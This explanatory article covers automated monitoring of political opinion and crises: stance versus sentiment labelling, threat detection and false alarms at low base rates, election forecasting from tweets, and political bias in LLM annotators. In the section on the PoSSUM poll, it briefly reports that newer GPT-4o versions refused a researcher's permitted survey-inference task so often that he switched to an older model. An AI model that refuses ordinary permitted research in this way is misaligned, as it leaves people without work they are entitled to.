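# Automated monitoring of political opinion and crises: uses, misuse and oversight

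## How software turns posts and news into scores

Automated monitoring of political opinion and crises uses software to read news reports and social media posts in bulk and assign each text a score or a category, such as "hostile to the government" or "threatens violence". The methods come from computational linguistics and from political science, where researchers sorted speeches and newspaper articles into categories by hand for decades before software could do it. Software can process millions of texts, compared with thousands for a team of human readers, which makes it practical to follow what people across a country post about a subject from day to day.

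Much of this work is routine. The OECD's *Social Media Analytics for Water Sector Issues* (2026), part of its catalogue of government AI projects, describes a water authority that sorts posts on X about its service. The authority follows the fairness principles of SDAIA, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. Its staff used to spend about four hours a day sorting posts, and the software now takes 10 to 20 seconds per hundred. It removes advertisements, promotions for water filters and replies from bots, then labels each remaining post as positive, neutral or negative, identifies the city and neighbourhood, and assigns the post to one of about seven types of problem. Managers see the results on a dashboard. The authority reports average accuracy of 95% and plans to link the system to its customer-service software so that a complaint on X automatically opens a service ticket.

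That planned link would let a system that counts complaints also act on individual people. A water company's customers would probably welcome this, since they want their leaks fixed. The same step matters much more when the posts are about politics.

Governments, companies and researchers all use these tools. Companies track what people post about their brands, which the trade calls social listening. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) mention a company that wants to know where people stand on its product, and note that some relevant posts may discuss only a competitor's product. Researchers use the software to measure opinion and to turn news reports into data on protests and wars.

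### From a post to a chart, an alert or a file

A health ministry might use a monitoring system to find out how people are reacting to a hospital closure. The system might come across a post like this invented one: "Wonderful news, the minister has closed our hospital. What a hero! Dust off the guillotine, we march on Saturday."

The system first collects posts, usually through an interface that the platform offers to other programs. Operators seldom collect everything. They request posts that contain certain words or come from a certain place, and this choice affects much of the result before any scoring begins. The hospital post names neither the minister nor the hospital, so a search for either name would miss it. Such posts are common. Mohammad and colleagues gathered more than two million tweets by searching for hashtags, deleted those hashtags from the text, and had people label about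 4,000 of the tweets. About 28% of the labelled tweets on Hillary Clinton contained neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", and 67% of those on legal abortion contained none of the obvious words for the subject. A wider search finds more of these posts but also more irrelevant ones, such as the filter advertisements that the water authority collected. Filtering by place also distorts the sample. The authority found that posts came disproportionately from big cities and added keywords to pick up smaller regions, but no search can capture the views of people who do not post.

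Next, a classifier, meaning any program that assigns a text to a category, attaches one or more labels to the post, often with a confidence score. The result is a database row containing the text, the time, the account, the labels and sometimes a place.

The operator decides how to use the rows. Counting them by day gives a chart of opinion on the closure. A rule can trigger an alert when a total jumps (if negative posts double within an hour, for example) or when a single post gets a particular label. Grouping the rows by account gives a file on each person, containing everything they have posted on the subject and how the software scored it. A system that produces the chart needs hardly any extra engineering to produce the files, because both come from the same table.

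### What the labels mean

Five kinds of label recur in political monitoring, and the hospital post fares differently under each.

| Task | Question | Hospital post |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Is the tone positive, negative or neutral? | Negative to most human readers; positive to a program that counts "wonderful" and "hero" |
| Stance | Is the author for or against a named person, party or policy? | Against the minister |
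| Emotion | What do readers think the author felt? | Anger |
| Threat detection | Does the text threaten or predict harm? | No, if the guillotine is a joke; yes, on a literal reading |
| Event coding | Who did what to whom, where and when? | Residents announce a protest against the minister |

Operators often use sentiment as a stand-in for stance, but it is a poor one. Stance needs a target fixed in advance. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. It is positive about Bush, but its writer probably opposes Donald Trump. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, cite a tweet that is negative in tone but clearly supports Clinton, because its writer is sad that she lost. Using roughly the same 4,000 tweets as Mohammad and colleagues, they found an association of only 0.12, on a scale from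 0 to 1, between the human labels for sentiment and stance. About a third of the tweets that opposed their target used positive language. A rise in "negative" posts about a policy is therefore not enough by itself to show that opposition has grown.

Emotion labels have a different limit. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a competition for emotion-detection software in more than 30 languages, a label records the emotion that most people believe the speaker might have felt. Annotators could tick several of six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and rate the strength of each. A chart of public fear made from these labels therefore shows how frightened the posts sound to readers.

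What threat-detection software flags depends heavily on how its operator defines a threat. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025) defines violence as the threat or use of physical force with a high likelihood of harm, including psychological harm. Under that definition, "I am going to kill you" counts even if the sender lives on the other side of the world. A news report of a shooting does not count, and neither does an ordinary user's call for the United States to invade Canada, because the user commands no army. The same words from the president could count. Satire and jokes about violence are also excluded, and the team expected software to have trouble with both. The three trained coders who labelled each of the 30,000 posts had difficulty too, disagreeing on 676 of them, nearly three times the 243 that a majority judged violent.

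Event coding usually works on news reports. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested software on a coding scheme called PLOVER, in which each event gets a source, a target and one of 15 categories for what the source does to the target. The categories depend on whether something has happened yet. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the code is THREATEN. If he stages it, the code is PROTEST, and if he ends it after negotiations, the code is YIELD. The march in the hospital post would also be coded THREATEN, since nobody has marched yet. The code doesn't imply violence here, so an analyst who combined these records with a threat detector's output would count planned marches as dangers.

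### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest way to assign labels is a word list. The program looks up the words of a text in a dictionary that gives them scores or categories, then adds up the results. For event coding, the dictionary contains names of actors and patterns of verbs. Experts have to compile the list, but the method needs no labelled examples and very little computing power, and anyone can trace why a text got its score. However, the program scores words by their literal meaning, so "wonderful" and "hero" make it label the hospital post a compliment. Word lists also become outdated as usage changes. In the comparison by He and colleagues, an established dictionary-based event coder did much worse than LLMs given even a short set of definitions.

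Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. The program by Mohammad and colleagues records which words, short phrases and fragments of words occur in each labelled tweet, then finds the weights that best separate favourable tweets from hostile ones. Later versions start from a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it to the labelled examples. Either way, labelling the examples is the most laborious part. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people judge each tweet and set aside 28% of the tweets because too few of the judges agreed. They also had to train a separate model for each target, since words that help detect a view on abortion are little help in detecting one on Clinton. Many languages have few labelled examples or none. The emotion competition offered 2,768 training texts in English, 901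 in Algerian Arabic and none in isiZulu.

A trained classifier tends to fail on text unlike its training examples. When Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on YouTube comments and tested it on their own dataset of posts from other platforms, it got 68.0% right, compared with 73.6% for one trained on those posts. Its misses included coded threats and political violence expressed through historical references, such as guillotines. Sarcasm is a bigger problem. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 posts from the Turkish forum Ekşi Sözlük and labelled each for hate speech and sarcasm. Classifiers trained on existing Turkish hate-speech data caught between 66% and 82% of the plainly worded hate, but only between 29% and 40% of the sarcastic hate.

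LLMs do not need training examples. The operator writes a codebook that lists the categories, their definitions and rules for doubtful cases, and the model applies it to each text. According to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), social scientists until recently put most of their effort into custom classifiers for single tasks, then began testing LLMs against them. LLMs are attractive because they can be cheap. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran 19 LLMs on 18 labelling tasks at a cost of about $43 to $7,900 per million texts, depending on the model.

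Price and convenience are a stronger argument for using LLMs than accuracy, which is still mixed. The best LLM on each task beat GPT-4's 2023 results on all but two tasks, but a fine-tuned classifier from 2023 was still ahead on 9 of the 17 tasks where a comparison was possible. This may not matter much to a monitoring agency, because adding a new category now takes an afternoon and a paragraph of instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples.

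It is less clear that the model follows the written definitions it is given. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by shuffling a codebook so that each category name came with another category's definition. A model that applied the written definitions would have changed its answers to match. On US news reports of protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original meaning of the names 56% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. Fine-tuning on labelled examples improved ordinary accuracy but made the models more likely to keep to the original meanings. A related study by He and colleagues found that fuller definitions and rules made the labels markedly better, but that listing the same entries in reverse order changed 21.2% of the labels.

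Swapping names is an artificial test, and a model could fail it but still apply a sensible definition well. Both studies also relied mostly on small models that anyone can download, and the leading commercial models may be steadier. Even so, if an agency writes a narrow definition of "threat" into its instructions, the model may label texts by the everyday sense of the word. The agency will not detect this if it measures accuracy only on texts where the two senses agree.

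LLMs err on sarcasm in the opposite direction from trained classifiers, by flagging posts that are not hateful. In the Turkish test, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, both older models by now, caught most of the sarcastic hate. They also flagged 77 of the 107 sarcastic posts that were not hateful, counting any post that at least one of them flagged, and many of these were political comment or criticism. The test is small, and its posts come from threads where hostility was likely, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary feeds. *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English, found a similar pattern, with LLMs repeatedly misclassifying sentences that mentioned political entities. Of the three methods, an LLM is therefore the most likely to put the person who wrote the hospital post on a list of dangerous people.

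An operator also cannot rely on confidence scores to catch the bad labels. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested a commercial "decision model", an inexpensive system that returns a category and a probability but no text. On most tasks its confidence was a fair guide to whether a label was right. On a test of empathy in support conversations, however, it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items, and 62% of those labels were wrong.

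### Totals and individuals

Errors affect a chart of overall opinion differently from a file on individuals. Suppose 1,000 people post about the hospital closure, 500 for it and 500 against. One program labels 100 supporters as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters. It is right about 80% of the people, but its chart correctly shows a split of 500 to 500 because its errors cancel out. A second program mislabels only 100 people, all sarcastic opponents whom it counts as supporters. It is right about 90% of the people, but its chart shows 600 for the closure and 400 against.

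A more accurate classifier can give a worse count of the texts in each category. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, raise this problem with the common practice of labelling every text and adding up the labels. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, had already observed that computer scientists mostly design their methods to classify single documents, while social scientists want proportions. Their method estimates the proportions without labelling every text. It finds the word patterns for each category in a small hand-labelled set, then works out which mix of categories would produce the patterns in the whole collection. Analysts who prefer to label and count can have people check a sample, measure the errors and adjust the total. Fang, Garcia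 Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to account for such errors in their statistics, because labels that look highly accurate can still bias the result.

None of this helps someone an agency keeps a file on, because an adjustment shows how many labels are wrong but not which ones. The first program's chart is perfect, but its database still attaches the wrong political view to 200 people. That is acceptable for researchers, who have no interest in any one author, but not for an agency that makes decisions about individual authors.

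Files on people can also contain views they never expressed. Aldayel and Magdy distinguish detecting the stance in what a user wrote from predicting a stance the user has never stated, which software infers from information such as the user's profile and network. A predicted view is harder to dispute than a label on a post because the person has no post to point to.

### Rare categories and false alarms

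Individual flags are also less reliable when the category is rare, as threats are. Three quantities describe this problem. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. The base rate is how common the category is among all the texts examined.

Suppose that 1,000,000 posts contain 100 real threats, and that a classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

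| | Real threats | Harmless posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's recall is 90%, but its precision is 0.9% (90 correct flags out of 10,089), so more than 99 in every 100 flagged posts are harmless. Accuracy does not reflect this problem, because the classifier labels 99% of the posts correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

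Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of the tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, puts the relation in a formula that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{LR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate and $LR$, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a true case than a false one. In the example it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be 99. At the example's base rate of 0.01%, it must be 9,999. With the same recall, that allows about 90 false alarms in the million.

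The base rate in the example is invented, but real ones are also low. Chen and colleagues found that 0.81% of the posts they collected were violent. The share was 1.56% on Parler, a lightly moderated right-wing platform, 0.73% on a forum for "incels", and 0.12% in political forums on Reddit. Their classifier was 73.6% accurate on a test set that they had deliberately made half violent to see whether the software could pick up any signal at all, which it did. If its error rate were the same for violent and non-violent posts, about one in 45 of its flags would be correct when it was run on all 30,000 posts.

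Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the score a post needs to be flagged, though they will then miss more threats. They can also search only posts where threats are more common, such as replies to a politician who has already received some. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores to match the actual probability of a threat does not help, because the same posts stay at the top of the list.

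The usual defence is that software only sifts and a person decides. In the example, sifting is useful because staff read 10,089 posts instead of a million and still find 90 of the 100 threats. At a minute each, that is about 168 hours of reading, roughly a month's work for one person. The defence holds if someone reads the flagged posts and a flag has no effect until then. It is weaker where flags accumulate in a file. In Pollanen's model, a tool counts recorded "risk markers" for two groups that have the same rate of real violence, but the police watch one group more closely. Harmless members of that group collect more markers, so more of them cross the threshold, which lowers the best precision the tool can reach for the group. The model is simplified and concerns arrest records, but a monitoring system that adds up a person's past flags counts in the same way.

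## Forecasting elections from tweets

An election forecast needs only totals, so mislabeling individual posts matters little if the errors cancel out. Forecasts can also be checked against an official count, which most opinion monitoring lacks. Researchers began checking tweet-based forecasts this way around 2010, when posts on Twitter (now X) were free and fairly easy to collect, while a telephone poll of a thousand people cost tens of thousands of dollars.

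### Two studies from 2010

In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) compared a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 with telephone polls. They selected messages containing a keyword, such as "jobs" for the economy or "obama" for the president, and checked them against a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. Each day's score was the number of messages with a positive word divided by the number with a negative one. Because the score fluctuated from day to day, they averaged it over a longer period, typically 15 days, and measured its correlation with the polls. A correlation of 100% would mean that the score and the polls rose and fell in exact proportion, and 0% would mean that they had no linear relationship.

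| Poll | Keyword | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup's daily index of economic confidence | jobs | 73% |
| The same index | job | 10% |
| The same index | economy | 7% |
| Barack Obama's approval as president, 2009 | obama | 72.5% |
| Support for Obama in election polls, 2008 | obama | −8% |

The study is famous for its two high correlations, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Obama's approval fell fairly steadily during 2009, and any two lines that slope downwards will correlate well. O'Connor and colleagues also tried to forecast the economic confidence index a month ahead. The tweets alone reached a correlation of 77.5%, the index's own latest value reached 80.4%, and the two together reached 81.0%, so adding tweets to the poll improved the forecast very little. The tone of tweets did not help predict the election itself.

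For *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, ahead of the German federal election on 27 September. The tweets named one of the six parties in parliament or a prominent politician from one of them. The researchers compared each party's share of the mentions with its share of the votes cast for the six. Both measures ranked the parties in the same order, and the average error was 1.65 percentage points. The largest error was for the Greens, who had 8% of the mentions and about 11% of the vote. The final polls from six research institutes were somewhat more accurate, but they cost far more to run.

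The team also scored the tweets for tone but did not use those scores in its forecast. A tweet attacking the Social Democrats therefore counted towards their total as much as one praising them.

### Which parties and which dates

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had collected during the campaign. With the same parties and dates, they got much the same result, an average error of 1.51 points. When they added the Pirate Party, a small party with a large online following, the average error rose to more than 9 points. The Pirates had 34.8% of the mentions, nearly twice as many as Chancellor Angela Merkel's CDU, but won 2.1% of the vote.

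Tweets are not an independent source of information if a forecaster needs opinion polls to decide which parties to count. Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the objection that everybody knew the Pirates would not get into parliament, and pointed out that people probably knew this from polls.

With the Pirates left out again, the average error also varied with the dates of the count, from 1.51 to 3.34 points. Counting tweets up to election day, the most natural choice, gave an error of 2.13 points. Forecasts were less accurate when they used tweets from closer to the vote.

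According to Gayo-Avello's *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues responded in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* that tweets could complement polls but not replace them, and that prediction had not been their main contribution. Gayo-Avello found this response unconvincing, given the title of the original paper.

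Gayo-Avello reviewed 14 attempts to predict elections from tweets, about half of them successful. He checked whether the predictions were more accurate than assuming that every party would repeat its last result. The table gives the average error of each method in percentage points.

| Election | Repeating the last result | Counting tweets | Scoring tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
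| German parliament, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | not tried |
| Six US races, 2010 | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Irish parliament, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore parliament, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | not tried |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 to 1.33 | 2.00 |

Forecasts based on tweet counts beat a simple baseline forecast in three of six elections. Forecasts based on the tone of tweets beat it in three of four, but those for Ireland and the Netherlands also used opinion polls, so the 2010 US races were the only success without polling data. Tone picked the right winner in three of those six races, whereas US incumbents usually win about nine times in ten. The size of the error was also a poor guide to whether a forecast was right. In Kentucky, tweet counts picked the right winner with an average error of 39.6 points.

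A later systematic review, *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), concluded that the volume of posts, with or without sentiment analysis, is probably a poor way to predict elections. It also noted that major elections are years apart, so a signal that predicted one election may have changed by the next.

### Why posts are not votes

Twitter users are not a representative sample of voters. Jungherr later attributed the Pirates' showing to who used Twitter in Germany at the time, according to *What Do Twitter Patterns around Elections Actually Tell Us?*, snurb.info's notes on one of his talks. Pollsters usually correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose candidate A is running against candidate B and the people who post about the race look like this.

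| Age group | Share of people posting | Share of voters | Support for A among people posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 45 and over | 20% | 50% | 40% |

If younger people are 80% of those who post but only half of voters, and candidate A is backed by 60% of younger posters and 40% of older ones, an unweighted count of posters puts A on 56%. Weighting the two age groups by their share of voters puts A on 50%. But this is right only if older people who post have the same views as older people who don't. If A's support among all older voters is 30%, A will get 45% of the vote, and the forecast will be 5 points too high even though it weights the age groups correctly.

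Gayo-Avello's earlier study of the 2008 US election ran into this problem. He found the ages of about 2,500 Twitter users by matching their names and counties to public records, and weighted their tweets by how heavily each age group had voted in 2004. The average error fell from 13.10 to 11.61 points, still about twice the error from assuming the previous result would repeat. He thought that researchers could in principle correct for demographics, but that with Twitter data alone they might never be able to correct for people choosing whether to tweet about politics.

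Reading tweets more accurately would not make them match public opinion. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) compared the positions annotators identified in tweets with surveys taken every other week. Where the two disagreed, the tweets consistently leaned liberal, against Donald Trump and in favour of masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Heavy users distort the count further. In the German data, 4% of users wrote more than 40% of the messages, on average at least 16 times as many per person as everyone else. Counting each account once would correct for this, but not for fake accounts.

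Errors in scoring the tone of tweets don't reliably cancel out, though O'Connor and colleagues had expected them to, given enough messages. Gayo-Avello checked a similar word-list program against users who had declared their vote in a tweet on election day in 2008. The program was right 88.8% of the time when it classified a user as an Obama voter, but 17.7% of the time when it classified one as a supporter of his opponent, John McCain. The method Gayo-Avello studied forecast an Obama victory even in Texas.

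All the reports in Gayo-Avello's review were also written after the result was known. Researchers had to choose keywords, dates and parties, and decide whether to count mentions or score tone. Each choice can change the answer substantially, as the gap between "job" and "jobs" shows. A researcher who already knows the result can settle on a combination that works without intending to cheat. Those who find no such combination tend not to publish, so the method looks more successful in the literature than it is.

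### Polling accounts instead of counting tweets

The most ambitious recent attempt, Cerina's *PoSSUM* (2025), avoids several of these faults. Cerina ran five polls of X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published them as he went. He picked accounts, had an LLM read each one, and treated the LLM's guesses as that person's survey answers, instead of counting tweets.

The last poll, from 17 to 26 October, covered about 1,050 people. Cerina searched for tweets about the election, and also for whatever else was trending, because people who tweet about politics are unusually likely to vote. He used an LLM, GPT-4o, to discard organisations, bots and people outside the United States, and to estimate each remaining user's sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote from their profile and recent posts. He stopped adding users of each type once he had enough. GPT-4o then read up to 40 more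 tweets from each user he kept and inferred how they would vote. A statistical model weighted these inferred votes to match the population of each state, using census data, a large survey and the 2020 results.

The poll predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. Its typical error on the margin between the two main candidates was 7.3 points overall and about 3 points in the seven swing states. Most of the overall error came from safe states, where the model pulled lopsided results towards the national average, which seldom changes the winner. The poll's uncertainty ranges were also too narrow, with its 90% ranges containing the true margin in only 61% of contests.

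Established pollsters were not clearly more accurate. In the states that each had polled, Cerina's error was 3.3 points lower than CNN/SSRS's, 1.1 lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than that of the *New York Times* and Siena, but 1.4 higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. His poll understated Trump's margin by an average of 2.6 points across the states. Conventional polls erred in the same direction, overstating Democratic margins by an average of 2.7 points across all offices, according to the *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) from AAPOR, the US association of opinion researchers. The figure in 2020 was 4.6 points.

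Gayo-Avello's lazy forecaster is harder to beat. Trump won six states in 2024 that he had lost in 2020, so copying the 2020 map would have got 45 of the 51 right. Repeating each state's 2020 margin would have produced a typical error of about 5 points, based on the official returns, compared with 7.3 for Cerina's model. In the swing states Cerina's model did better, with an error of 3 points against nearly 4. His model was also given the 2020 results, so some of its accuracy came from the same data as the lazy forecast.

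The posts did contribute some information, though. GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023, before the parties had chosen their candidates, yet the poll showed a swing of 8.7 points towards Trump among Black voters, close to the 8.4 in the average of other polls. Among Hispanic voters, it showed a swing of only 1.1 points, against 18.9 in the other polls. Cerina suspects that the model labelled right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because of a stereotype that minorities don't vote Republican. The polls also overstated support for the minor candidates Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West by at least 3 points each.

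The method also builds a file on each person in the sample, with guesses at their age, income, race and vote. Newer versions of GPT-4o refused the task so often that the researcher used an older one for the whole campaign.

A different method uses LLMs in place of poll respondents, without analyzing anyone's posts. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested it on survey questions in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) applies it to the 2021 Czech election, after the election had taken place.

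### The price of tweets

Cerina had access to far less Twitter data than researchers did in 2010. O'Connor and colleagues collected their billion tweets partly from a live feed that supplied a roughly random sample of everything on the site. By 2024, X's basic service charged $100 for 10,000 tweets and let Cerina search only the previous seven days, and he considered the higher tiers prohibitively expensive. At the basic rate, a billion tweets would cost $10 million. Two programs that academics had used to collect tweets, rtweet and academictwitteR, are defunct.

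Losing the random sample matters more than the cost, because researchers must now depend on the search words they choose. Cerina put all the candidates into one query because, he warns, searching for each one separately would return too many supporters of the small parties.

Checking other people's work has also become harder. Jungherr and colleagues could show how including the Pirate Party changed the German forecast because they had collected their own tweets during the same campaign. Under the terms Cerina worked with, a sceptic would have to pay for a comparable collection before knowing whether there was a problem to find. A government agency or large company that can afford the top tier does not have this difficulty.

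### Dating a shift in attention

Tweets are much better at showing when people start talking about something. In the 2008 data, the share of messages containing a given word jumped when there was news. On 5 November, the day after the presidential election, nearly 15% of tweets in the sample contained "obama". A survey taken every other week could not show which day a change like that happened.

Tweets make a bad poll because people post when something happens rather than when a pollster asks them. The 2021 comparison with surveys found that tweets about masks, vaccines and lockdowns clustered around events such as the start of a mandate. The same clustering is useful to a campaign or newsroom that wants to know which day a story drew wide attention.

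A rise in tweets about a candidate does not necessarily mean that the candidate is gaining support. In 2008, the number of tweets that mentioned Obama had a 79% correlation with his support in the polls, but the number that mentioned McCain also correlated with Obama's support, at 74%. O'Connor and colleagues suggested that both names marked election news, most of which was good for Obama.

Even Cerina's polls, which were designed to follow opinion over time, have not been shown to do so. When he compared their movements with those of the polling average, the result was inconclusive, partly because five polls are too few to establish a trend. YouGov did little better on the same test. A campaign can use a spike in tweets to choose which day to ask about, but it still has to ask voters whether they changed their minds.

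## Tests of how well models read political text

An election result shows whether a forecast was right, but it does little to explain why a forecast was wrong. The software may have misread the posts, or the people posting may have been unlike the voters. To test only how well the software reads, researchers have people label a sample of texts and check how often the software gives the same labels.

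### Tone is a poor guide to position

Many analysts score the tone of posts and report it as support or opposition. Bestvater and Monroe (2022), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, measured the errors this can cause. They began with the Women's March, the protests of 21 January 2017 against the incoming Trump administration. An earlier study had run a word list called VADER over 2.5 million tweets about the marches, found the tone mostly positive and concluded that the movement had broad support. But people who support a protest usually have a grievance, and many supporters of the marches were furious. One tweeted that a "misogynistic pig" controlled the nation, while an opponent wrote of feeling blessed to live in a country where they could run a business and had no need to protest.

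Bestvater and Monroe labelled about 20,000 tweets about the March by hand for tone and stance. They did the same with tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018 led to angry hearings over an allegation of sexual assault. They also used answers to a survey that asked Americans what in politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. For these answers, they took the tone from the question and the person's stance on Donald Trump from other answers in the survey. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

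| Texts | Positive in tone | In favour | Tone and stance disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,612 tweets on the Women's March | 70% | 87% | 22% |
| 7,146 survey answers on Trump | 43% | 40% | 24% |
| 3,660 tweets on Kavanaugh | 25% | 54% | 51% |

Software that judged tone perfectly would still make these errors in measuring support, because the tone labels came from people. On Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, it would report 25% support when the true figure was 54%, because opponents were angry at the nominee and supporters were angry at the people holding up his confirmation.

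Tone and stance disagreed slightly more often in the survey answers than in the March tweets, but the survey total was only three points out because hopeful opponents of Trump happened to roughly balance his worried supporters. In the March tweets, supporters wrote 3,723 negative tweets and opponents wrote only 494 positive ones, so most of the errors pushed the total in the same direction.

Even an accurate tone classifier can measure stance poorly. Bestvater and Monroe trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise tone in the Kavanaugh tweets. It scored 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When they used its tone labels to measure stance, it scored 0.58, hardly better than guessing. The same model trained on stance labels scored 0.94. This test was easier than real monitoring because every text took a side.

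Classification errors do more damage when an analyst asks who holds an opinion. Bestvater and Monroe estimated each user's ideology from the accounts they followed. In the hand-labelled tweets, conservatives were far more likely to support Kavanaugh. With the tone classifier's labels, the relationship disappeared, and an analyst would have concluded that few Americans of any politics wanted him on the court. The stance classifier recovered the relationship but underestimated the effect of ideology by more than a third, so even a good classifier's errors can make two groups look more alike than they are.

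With LLMs, operators have little reason to rely on tone, because they can ask for the author's stance on a named target. *Stay Tuned*, a comparison in *Political Analysis* of ways to detect stance with LLMs, found that elaborate prompts improved on the basic model but did worse than fine-tuning it on labelled examples.

### Who is criticising whom

A political sentence often names several people, and a label is useful only if the software attaches it to the right one. Iakovlev (2026), in *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, tested this on debates in the United Kingdom, Hungary and Italy. An LLM received one speech at a time in the original language, along with the country and year. It listed the politicians and parties mentioned, described how the speaker referred to each, and rated the speaker's attitude from −5 (strong dislike) to +5 (strong liking). Iakovlev instructed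 it to rate the attitude to the person or party and ignore their circumstances. He withheld the speaker's name and party to keep the model from assuming that politicians dislike their opponents.

Models before the GPT-4 generation often confused who was acting against whom. Given the phrase "the ruling party suffocates the opposition-governed cities", weaker models identified the opposition as the one doing the suffocating. A monitoring system with this fault would record criticism of the government as criticism of its opponents. By 2026, leading open models, which anyone can download, largely avoided this mistake.

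To check the models, a human coder coded a sample of speeches using the same instructions. Iakovlev pooled the mentions that either the coder or the model had found, removed any that were not in the speech, and measured the share of the pool that each had found. The coder's share varies between rows for the same country because each model added different mentions to the pool.

| Parliament | Model | Found by model | Found by human | Correlation of ratings | Average gap in ratings |
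|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | GPT-4o | 86% | 62% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Hungary | Gemma 4 | 81% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Italy | GPT-4o | 59% | 65% | 0.71 | 1.53 |
| Italy | Gemma 4 | 60% | 72% | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| UK | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 80% | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| UK | Gemma 4 | 69% | 85% | 0.47 | 1.02 |

None of the models reported a mention that wasn't in the text in these samples. Gemma 4, an open model far smaller than many competing models, did about as well as the OpenAI models. The models found more mentions than the human coder in Hungary and fewer in the other two countries.

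The ratings are accurate enough for averages over many speeches but not for judging one speaker, because a gap of 1 to 1.5 points is about the distance between neutrality and mild criticism. The UK index, built from about 2.5 million mentions, shows no rise in hostility during the Brexit years. MPs may have stayed civil in the chamber while they quarrelled elsewhere. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini, which produced the UK ratings and missed a third of the mentions in the test, may not have detected the change. The validation sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

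### Political lean in the labels

Some evidence supports Iakovlev's precaution of hiding the speaker's party. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeats with LLMs an experiment that researchers had run on people. Coders judged political statements as positive, neutral or negative, and the same statement appeared under different Austrian party names or under none. The Green Party's name made human coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and LLMs 46 points more likely. Every party name influenced the LLMs more than it influenced people. The names of the Greens and Social Democrats made labels more positive, the conservative People's Party made them slightly more negative, and the far-right Freedom Party made them much more negative.

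A party name can be legitimate evidence because it helps a reader interpret a vague statement. But if a model uses the name, its label partly reflects the party's reputation, and a study that compares parties using such labels will partly measure the model's assumptions about them. Researchers can hide party names when they are stored in a separate field, as in parliamentary records. This is harder with social media posts, whose authors put party names in the text.

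Models also handle some parties' language less well. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested ten models on party texts in 37 languages. They measured how well a model could predict a text $t$ using the number of bits per character,

$$-\frac{1}{C(t)}\log_2 P(t),$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the model gives the text and $C(t)$ is its length in characters. A higher figure means the model found the text harder to predict. They then ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, with 4 points for the most predictable family and 0 for the least, so that equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties 0.4 to 0.8.

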